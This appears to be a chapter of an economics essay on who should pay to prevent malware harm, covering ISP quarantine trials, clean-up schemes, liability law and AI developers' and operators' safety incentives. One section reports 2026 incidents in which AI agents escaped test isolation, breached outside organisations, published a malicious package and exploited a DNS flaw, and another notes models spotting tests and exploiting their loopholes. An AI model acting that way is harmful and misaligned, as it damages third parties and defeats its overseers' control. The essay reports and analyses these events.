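An internet provider knows which customer is behind an internet address, which the victim of an attack doesn't. Home broadband providers are also well placed to act, since nearly 88% of the Mirai-infected addresses that Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) could classify in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* were in home broadband networks.

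They studied a European provider with several million customers. Every day the provider received a list of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, and quarantined those customers' connections. A quarantined customer who opened a browser saw a notice about the infection and how to remove it, and could otherwise reach only 41 approved websites, including online banking, webmail and a forum for elderly people. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, ask the provider's staff for help, or wait 30 days.

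Between November 2017 and April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned newly infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notice. They monitored each customer's address for signs of infection and counted a device as clean after 14 days only if it also showed no signs of infection for the following 21 days.

| | Quarantine | Email only | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
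| Customers | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Clean after 5 days | 88% | 55% | 60% |
| Clean after 14 days | 92% | 77% | 74% |
| Median time infected | 26 hours | 74 hours | 66 hours |

Email had no measurable effect. Only half of the emailed customers who gave interviews remembered receiving the message, and some customers suspected that the provider's notices were phishing, as security advice had taught them to. Quarantine did better than no notice by 18 percentage points, but because the groups were small, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points.

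Surprisingly, 74% of the customers who were told nothing recovered. Mirai is stored only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removes it. But when the researchers restarted infected devices in a laboratory, all but one were reinfected within an hour, including a router in under two minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five had another infection in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

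Under quarantine, customers still have to do the cleanup, but only those with an infected device, and they often did it badly. About a third said they had run antivirus software on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. Around four in ten unplugged a device, which does work. About half phoned the help desk, and 22 of the 137 quarantined customers complained that they couldn't work. Some were running small businesses on a household connection.

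Quarantine is worthwhile only if an infected device would do more harm than it costs to clean. If a help call costs the provider $10, Herley's figure for a bank's password reset, and a quarantined customer loses an hour, each quarantine costs about $20. It takes five or six quarantines to clean one device that would otherwise still have been infected two weeks later, so each extra clean device costs about $110. The rough estimates of harm per botnet device in the earlier section on neglected machines ranged from $10 to about $1,000, so quarantine may or may not be worthwhile. This rough calculation somewhat understates the benefit of quarantine, because it ignores the attacks that a device can't take part in while it is cut off.

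Quarantine costs much less than general advice because a provider with a list of infected addresses can limit its effort to the customers who already have the problem. If three million customers each spent ten minutes a year checking their devices, their time would be worth $7.25 million, while a thousand quarantines would cost about $20,000.

But the provider has little reason to quarantine infected customers. It pays for the help calls and risks losing customers (six of the 137 threatened to leave), while most of the benefit goes to strangers. The provider in the study didn't quarantine its business customers or the customers of its cheaper brand. Its daily list of infected addresses was also far from complete, since the researchers' own sensors detected roughly ten times as many. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, his slides on a later study of Mirai, Noroozian writes that quarantine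 "works but is costly". He adds that many of the exploited devices are the providers' own routers, which a provider can presumably fix without involving the customer much.

### National clean-up schemes

Several governments, including those of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, have tried to improve providers' incentives by helping with the cost. They set up centres that collect reports of infected machines, pass them to the providers and offer customers tools or a call centre. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tested whether these schemes had sped up the removal of Conficker, a Windows worm that began spreading in November 2008.

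Conficker suits such a test because its creators lost control of it early. Security specialists took over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, so the number of infections then depended mostly on clean-up. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten used logs of those contacts to estimate how fast infections fell in 62 countries. In the median country they fell by 37% a year, and nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Countries with a national scheme did no better than the others (p = 0.54, so chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one observed).

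The state of each country's computers before any cleanup did matter. The level of technological development and the share of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in how bad the outbreak became. At the same level of development, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable computer as countries with little. People with pirated copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the copy.

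The schemes may have failed because providers saw Conficker as harmless once its creators had lost control of it. If so, the providers were mistaken, because a machine with one old infection is probably open to others. Depending on the counting method, between 6% and 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a program that steals from bank accounts, also had Conficker.

Asghari (2016), in *Cybersecurity via Intermediaries*, made a different comparison and found a more favourable result. He estimated infection rates at 262 providers in 60 countries, using data on Conficker and on machines that send spam. Providers in countries with a national centre had about 18% fewer Conficker infections and 24% fewer spam-sending machines, after controlling for unlicensed software, provider size and other factors.

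The two results are compatible if the countries that set up centres already had fewer infections, for reasons that his model doesn't capture. In that case the centres would appear to reduce infections, even though infections would fall no faster after they opened. Neither study assigned the schemes at random, so the evidence doesn't settle whether they work. I put more weight on the study of how fast infections fell, because a clean-up scheme ought to affect that most directly.

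Asghari also found that just 50 providers, all large and well-known, had more than half of the infected machines on their networks. Infection rates differed more than tenfold even among providers in the same country, which face the same competitors and laws. Bigger providers tended to do better, probably because they have automated the handling of reports and each clean-up costs them less. So a provider can choose to do much more than its rivals and stay in business. A government that wants fewer infections has to persuade dozens of companies, rather than the millions of users it would need to persuade through public advice.

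### Should providers be liable?

Persuasion might not be enough, and some lawyers would make internet service providers pay for the harm. Douglas Lichtman made this case in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (winter 2004–2005), based on a paper he wrote with Eric Posner.

Lichtman begins with a shop whose delivery driver causes accidents. If the driver can pay for them, the law needn't make the shop liable, because the two can agree on who bears the risk and who inspects the brakes. This doesn't work when the wrongdoer can't pay or can't be found, or when the parties can't negotiate. Malware authors hide, often abroad, and could never pay for damage in the billions. Internet service providers could in theory promise to compensate each other for harm from their customers, but there are too many providers, and the promises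 would soon be out of date. So the law has to turn to someone well placed to stop the harm. Providers can notice unusual traffic, much as card companies notice unusual purchases.

Lichtman answers two objections to provider liability. The first is that it will raise prices and drive away customers whose presence online benefits other people. He replies that friends and shops can reward those customers themselves, and that a busy restaurant also brings trade to its neighbours but still has to obey the health code. The second objection is that subscribers will take less care if the provider pays. He agrees, but notes that the law holds drivers responsible even though pedestrians can look before they cross the road. He concludes that liability should cover the precautions that providers can take most efficiently and leave the rest to subscribers.

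The quarantine trial supports his premise that providers can do something useful. It gives less support to his view that a cautious provider would do little harm by occasionally delaying an innocent program, because a provider that cuts off a whole household can stop someone earning a living. A provider that had to pay for attacks but not for disconnecting people would disconnect too many.

Making providers liable for all the harm might also change less than he hoped. If an infection does only $10 of damage, a provider would rather pay the $10 than spend about $28 on the help calls needed to clean one extra device. On those figures that would be the right choice, but the victims would then have to prove their losses and trace them to one customer's device. Asghari lists difficulties of this kind, including harm that spreads from one victim to the next and firms that go bankrupt or set up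 shell companies to avoid paying. He expects more from peer pressure, reputation and coordination by regulators. A narrower duty seems more practical, such as requiring providers to act on reliable reports within a few days.

### Updates that install themselves

A software vendor can remove most of the effort of patching by installing updates without asking the owner. It can also find a new patch's faults by sending it to 1% of machines and watching for crashes before releasing it to the rest. Owners can't solve this problem separately, because each gains by letting others find the faults first, and if everyone waits, nobody finds them.

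The Windows computers in the university study fetched updates almost at once, while Mac users, who dislike the interruption, took about two weeks. Flash Player, a browser add-on, has a long record of security flaws, but DeKoven and colleagues found that Windows computers that updated it had incidents about as often as Windows computers in general. They credit aggressive updating along with public awareness. By contrast, a third of machines still lacked the patch for the Conficker worm in January 2009, although Microsoft had published it before the worm appeared. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend that security updates install by default, even on unlicensed copies.

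Automatic updates take up users' time. A five-minute restart each month adds up to an hour a year, and Herley valued an hour from every American adult online at $2.6 billion. Automatic updates also concentrate risk, because one vendor's carelessness can quickly harm millions of computers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and the NotPetya attackers spread their program through an update to M.E.Doc. These risks are a reason to test updates, release them in stages, and let hospitals and factories choose when to install them. They aren't much of a reason to ask households to patch by hand, since households would install the same faulty update a little later.

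Lichtman suggested that Microsoft could go further and block internet access for any computer whose software was more than, say, ten days out of date, much as schools require vaccinations. He guessed that the company held back because it feared antitrust authorities. Such a rule would end free riding among Windows users, but it would also cut off people whose computers can't run the latest version, and the vendor gains from selling them new computers.

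### Paying people to patch, or making them

Where owners must still act, a government or vendor can change what they gain from acting. In the earlier example, a patch takes $5 of effort and is worth $2 to the owner and $18 to strangers. Paying $18 to everyone who installs it would align the owner's interest with society's. An owner who needs $5 of effort to patch would then do it. An owner who needs $25 of effort, perhaps because the patch breaks an old program, would rightly refuse, because the patch prevents only $20 of harm. A legal duty to patch would make both comply, at a net loss of $5 in the second case.

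In *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006), Terrence August and Tunay Tunca compared leaving users alone, making patching compulsory, paying a rebate for patching and taxing the use of the program, and worked out when each policy does best. In their model, people value a program differently, patching is costly, and every unpatched user adds to the risk for the others.

For software that people buy, a rebate is best for both society and the vendor's profits when the security risk and the cost of patching are both high. When either is low, leaving users alone is better. For free software, a tax on use is usually best, because with no price to deter them, many people use a program they hardly value and won't patch. If both the risk and the cost of patching are low, a rebate is better for free software too. Compulsory patching isn't the best policy in any of these cases.

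Their result partly supports Herley, because in a range of cases the best policy towards people who don't patch is to do nothing. It also gives a software company a selfish reason to pay for patching, since buyers will pay more for a program when other users keep it safe. Rebates require a way to check who has patched, though, and someone has to fund them. Both problems shrink when the vendor installs the patch itself.

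### What manufacturers have to pay for by law

Britain and the European Union now make manufacturers pay for some of this prevention, and the EU also makes them pay for some of the damage. These are the main rules as of December 2026.

| Law | When it applies | What the manufacturer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK product security rules, under an act of 2022 | Since 29 April 2024 | Passwords that are unique to each device or that the user sets; a contact for reports of flaws; a published minimum period for security updates |
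| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Secure design and default settings; free security updates, normally for at least five years; prompt reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data when a product is defective |

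The British rules deal directly with the weakness that Mirai exploited. They also require a manufacturer to state how long it will supply updates, but not to supply any. A buyer can compare two cameras on this, but has little reason to if they don't care about harm to strangers. The rules don't cover ordinary laptops and desktop computers. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

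The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. Manufacturers must handle flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless the product has a shorter life. Where it makes sense, security updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

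Neither law makes manufacturers compensate anyone, but the Product Liability Directive does, and it now treats software as a product. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a missing security update, even if the product was safe on the day of sale. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A hacker's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, for instance by failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage, so owners still have some reason to look after their own devices, as Lichtman wanted.

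The directive does little for the third parties whom Herley left out. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury or for damage to property or data, not for financial loss alone. If hijacked cameras knock a shop's website offline, the shop can't use the directive to recover its lost sales from the camera maker. The EU has instead dealt with harm to third parties mainly by requiring prevention, with regulators deciding how much is enough. This is probably because a large attack may involve thousands of devices from dozens of makers, and the victim could hardly prove what share of the harm each maker caused.

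### Where the principle breaks down

The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply can't always be made to do so. A small electronics firm abroad may ignore a European fine, and a bankrupt one can't write updates. The EU laws partly address this by making companies further down the supply chain responsible too. Importers may sell only products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, and under the directive an injured person can claim against the importer, the manufacturer's EU representative or sometimes the warehouse company that ships the goods. An importer can't repair the software, but it can refuse to stock the product, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to check the product first. A shopper who orders directly from a foreign website may bypass most of these checks.

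The principle also works only if the cheapest avoider would rather prevent the harm than cause it, and this was apparently not true of Videostrong, whose TV boxes were infected. A duty to supply updates would have given such a company another way to put malware on its customers' devices. In cases like this, the police, courts and retailers have to act, and buyers can do almost nothing before the purchase.

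Old equipment is a bigger gap. The security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply to products that reach the market from December 2027. Manufacturers must also report exploited flaws in the routers and cameras that people already own, but the other requirements will not cover those devices. Even a new router may outlast its five years of updates. Once the updates stop, the manufacturer is no longer the least-cost avoider. The owner may be, because they can throw the router away, but they have to pay for a new one and most of the benefit goes to strangers.

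Sometimes no single party can prevent the harm. A camera sold with a unique password is still easy to hijack if the owner changes the password to 1234, and an internet provider can't tell from outside which device in a house is infected. The law then has to divide responsibility, as it does between drivers and pedestrians, and each side will be tempted to leave the work to the other. But the users' share can be small. If the provider owns an outdated router, it can send a new one, and the customer only has to plug it in.

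## Do AI developers face the same incentive to underinvest in safety?

An AI developer, an organisation that trains and releases AI models, is usually the least-cost avoider, like the camera manufacturer. But it has an incentive to prevent a harm only if it bears enough of that harm itself.

### Herley's inequality for a developer

Herley's inequality and its wider version, which adds strangers' losses E, both work for a developer, though each term now covers something different.

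| Term | Home computer owner | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost | Time spent on updates and passwords | Staff, computing power, and sales lost while testing delays a release |
| Δp | Lower risk that an attacker takes over the machine | Lower risk that a model causes an accident or helps a criminal |
| H | Unrefunded losses and hours of clean-up | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers, a lower share price |
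| E | Losses of a botnet's victims | Losses of customers, strangers and, in the worst case, everyone |

Suppose a delay for extra testing costs a developer $1 billion and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If the accident would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion, the delay is worth $200 million to the developer and $2.2 billion to society. A developer that counted only its own losses would skip the testing, like the owner who refuses the $5 patch.

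But developers have far more to lose than home users. Before Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, analysts expected it to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If an accident would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, the $1 billion delay pays for itself when it lowers the risk of an accident by more than 0.1 percentage points.

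But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused an accident that did $50 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion, or 2% of the damage. The gap between private and social benefit is therefore widest for the largest harms.

Developers also know more than home users about the risks of their products. Many router owners don't know that a stranger is using their connection, whereas a developer employs specialists in the dangers of its own product. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so one company's carelessness makes a noticeable difference, unlike one camera in a botnet of three million.

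A developer's reputation gives it another reason to be careful, but it shares part of that reputation with its rivals. According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm. A careful developer can therefore be harmed by a careless one's accident, so its own care protects it less, as with Kunreuther and Heal's airlines. The careless developer passes some of the damage to its competitors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures.

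Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial incentives can spur what *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls a race to the bottom, but he thinks competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in that practice.

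This account comes from an interested party, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. The mechanism also rewards only what outsiders can see, and a recruit who admires a company's published safety policy will rarely know if the company has cut its testing from six weeks to three.

### What an unmeasured worst case does to the calculation

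Herley's complaint about specialists who argue from the worst case has more force for AI, because the worst case is much worse. Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a life is worth $10 million, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a safeguard that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion. Nobody can measure so small a change, so anyone who asserts one can justify almost any burden, and a useless test is as easy to justify as a useful one.

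The same trick can be used to argue against safety. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a delay postpones by six weeks a technology that would save a million lives a year. About 115,000 more people would then die, so the delay is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 70,000. People will support the delay if they think it lowers the risk by one in 10,000 and oppose it if they think the reduction is one in a million, but neither group has data to support its estimate.

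There is no record to learn from, so we can't conclude that p is zero. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

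Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. But most such measures remain voluntary, so the company that would pay for a safeguard generally also decides whether it needs one.

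Herley's remedy is to measure how often each kind of harm happens. This is possible for everyday AI failures, such as bad advice, abusive replies and help with petty crime, and economists can model the incentives to prevent them.

### A model provider and its customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

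The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency can add training for its own chatbot before competing for travellers. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every agency, but less than training designed for that agency's work.

Suppose there are ten agencies and a unit of safety training costs $1 million, whoever does it. If the provider does n units, each agency benefits as much as if it had done √n units itself. Each agency wants the equivalent of 10 units in total and does the remainder itself.

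| Provider's training | Benefit to each agency | Each agency adds | Total cost to all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 units | 2.5 units | 7.5 units | $81.25 million |
| 25 units | 5 units | 5 units | $75 million |

The industry would be better off with 25 units than with 6.25, because the increase costs the provider $18.75 million and saves the agencies $25 million. But the provider shares in that saving only by charging higher fees. If it has the same bargaining power as each agency and charges a subscription, it recovers half the saving, $12.5 million. That is less than the increase costs, so it stops at 6.25 units.

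Together, the agencies could cover the missing $6.25 million and still gain. They don't, because each bargains alone and the provider's extra training would help all of them. The owner at the centre of Naghizadeh and Liu's star-shaped network was in a similar position.

In this example the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making any chatbot less safe, since each ends up with the equivalent of 10 units either way. Tsoy finds the same result whenever the customers do some safety training of their own.

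The agencies tend to provide more training than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. That agency gains, but the industry as a whole does not, because the business only moves from one agency to another. If the ten agencies' services are moderately similar and doubling the training halves the accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency provides twice as much training as would maximise their combined profit.

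That result is less reassuring once travellers' losses are counted. On the same figures, the agencies train about 3% more than is best for companies and travellers together, as long as travellers bear none of the harm from accidents. In an appendix, Tsoy adds uncompensated harm to consumers. If more training can prevent this harm, the 3% excess disappears once travellers lose about 8 cents for every dollar that the same accidents cost the agencies. If travellers lose a dollar for every dollar, the agencies train about a quarter too little. Underinvestment therefore returns at a fairly small E.

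Tsoy also examines minimum standards. A rule for the finished chatbots makes them safer if it requires more than the agencies would have done anyway, but a rule for the provider may have no effect on safety. In the example, requiring 25 units from the provider would save the companies $6.25 million, but the agencies would cut their own training by the same amount and travellers would be no safer. The provider would have to do more than 100 units before any chatbot improved. Neither rule makes the chatbots less safe, but a very strict one could lead agencies to give up the model or the provider to leave the market.

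If a regulator only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the amount of safety training stays the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover the bill. New liability, for harm that nobody currently pays for, increases safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the product less profitable, and everyone invests less.

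Gordon and Loeb found that a company acting in its own interest would spend at most 37% of its expected loss from security breaches on preventing them. Tsoy's formula for the cost of accidents has the same form as one that Gordon and Loeb used, so the same limit should apply to an AI developer's spending on safety, however much other people stand to lose.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. In this analysis, adding rival providers lowers fees but doesn't change the amount of safety training. That result is hard to reconcile with what developers say about their rivals, probably because Tsoy's providers compete on price and not on who finishes first.

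### Racing to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

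The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, a disaster ruins everyone, including the winner. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and a victory on those terms is worth about s − Δ to it. Accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e). The team behind will therefore undercut the leader when

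s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, when s > Δ/e

The leader can't raise its safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between teams, without risking being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose complete safety.

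The next table shows the chance of disaster calculated from their equations, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their relative positions. Two teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A team that doesn't know its position may be far ahead or hopelessly behind, so a small cut will seldom change the outcome.

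Unlike the owner of a camera hijacked for a botnet, who loses almost nothing, these teams would all lose everything in a disaster. They take the risk anyway because the alternative is to let a rival win and perhaps take the same risk.

The percentages depend on a single prize, a single possible disaster and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, so they aren't forecasts. A developer whose customers pay for reliability may lose little by being careful. Still, some of the conditions that make a race dangerous are present. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Public tests let each company see roughly where it stands. Enmity between American companies may be modest, but Amodei's statement that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" implies a good deal of enmity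 between countries.

### When AI agents reached other people's systems

Developers' conduct in 2026 is a better guide than any of these equations. That summer, AI agents (AI systems that take actions on computers) got into outside organisations' systems during tests run by the agents' developers.

The largest case involved OpenAI. In July it was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's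 technical report.

The immediate harm fell on Hugging Face, a third party, but OpenAI's own training was also delayed. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic's case was similar. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious package in a public Python software library, and it ran on 15 systems. The organisations presumably had to investigate and clean up. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused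 the riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months, after its agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) attributes the pause to experimental models that exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, to reach outside services. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked.

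All of this happened during the developers' own testing and training, before any customer was involved, so the customer pressure in Tsoy's analysis was absent. The affected organisations had no more say over that testing and training than Dyn had over the cameras that Mirai hijacked.

OpenAI's September repair blocked internet access within 11 days, so the company could probably have done this earlier, although the block may make some kinds of training slower or less useful. OpenAI may have weighed the precaution and rejected it, as Herley's users supposedly do, but it seems more likely that it underestimated p. Until July it had little experience of hundreds of agents cooperating to break out of a test. If so, its engineers made the same mistake as someone who has dismissed fifty certificate warnings without harm, because they had more expertise but not much more relevant experience.

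### Pausing at one's own expense

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the race model, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so it falls as the lead shrinks. Anthropic's new policy similarly allows less caution when its lead is small. The company can defend the policy as good for society as well as for itself, because if the most careful developer pauses, a less careful one may take the lead.

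OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence against the view that AI developers act only out of self-interest. It paused training twice and, according to a September Reuters report, cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI lost time or sales with each decision while its rivals kept working.

But the pauses followed security failures, most of them public, when lawsuits, new rules and lost customers had become much more likely. A company that cared only about its own losses might have done the same. The cancelled release is no clearer evidence of concern for others, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

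On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's most recent delay. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of Anthropic's lead.

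UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of the company's engineers had also moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were moving. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

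*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, and smaller-scale research continued. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing, and Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would be legally risky, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

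METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Stopping completely for six weeks would slow the race only slightly, because at that pace the company would still advance almost 1.8 times as far in the other 46 weeks as it did in a full year at the old speed.

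Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but funds that track an MSCI index had to buy the stock at that day's close, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. If shareholders thought the delay would cost them little, or would protect them against a disaster that would cost more, then at least this much safety is in developers' own financial interest and they need no persuading. It is unknown whether the same is true of a longer delay. Anthropic warned in the same October filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

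The filing also weakens the idea that Anthropic will slow down much further alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that the company won't limit the pace of frontier development by itself, beyond admitting outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can take over building their successors. The November delay goes a little further than that reading allows. In his commentary on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

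Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He wants Congress to bind every frontier developer, and UA.News quotes him as saying that the "only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". His support for such rules is what one would expect from a developer that would take more precautions if its rivals had to take them too. It isn't proof of good faith, because rules can also suit an established company that can afford to comply.

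## Is it reasonable for people who run AI agents to skip the safeguards?

An AI operator is a person or organisation that runs an AI system built on someone else's model. Operators are in much the same position as Herley's computer user. Developers and security specialists recommend precautions that take time every day, and operators usually decide alone whether to use them. The best-studied operators are programmers who use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer.

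### What careful use takes

The most tiresome safeguard is approving an agent's actions one by one. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and command by default, so users couldn't start a long task and walk away, as Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

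An operator can also limit what the agent can reach, for example by withholding passwords or customer records. That makes the agent less useful, since it can't answer email without access to the mailbox. Or the operator can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability.

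Agents also need updates. OpenClaw is a free assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their email and calendars. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* counted 602 published security advisories for it between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. One update can fix many flaws, but an operator who took a minute to read each advisory would have needed ten hours over those fifteen weeks.

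### Fifty requests a day

Suppose an agent sends its operator 50 approval requests a day, and each takes five seconds to read. Reading them all takes about four minutes a day, or 25 hours a year. Suppose also that the only possible loss is 10 hours of the operator's own clean-up. Approving everything unread is then rational for the operator, even if the loss is certain to happen that year, because 25 hours of reading would save only 10 hours of clean-up.

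When harm to strangers is counted, reading is worthwhile only if it also prevents harm to them worth more than about 15 further hours of the reader's time. That is roughly $220 at Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour, or $920 for a programmer whose time is worth $60 an hour.

The example assumes that the agent works every day of the year and that the operator can lose at most 10 hours. That limit is far too low for someone whose agent can delete a company's database. The example also favours reading, because it assumes that the loss is certain and that careful reading always prevents it. If the loss had a 10% chance of happening each year, the total harm would have to be worth about 250 hours to justify the reading. The next table still treats the loss as certain but assumes that the reader misses some harmful requests.

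| Share of harmful requests that the reader catches | Third-party harm needed to justify reading |
|---|---|
| All | 15 hours |
| Half | 41 hours |
| 13.6% | 176 hours |
| 5% | About 500 hours |

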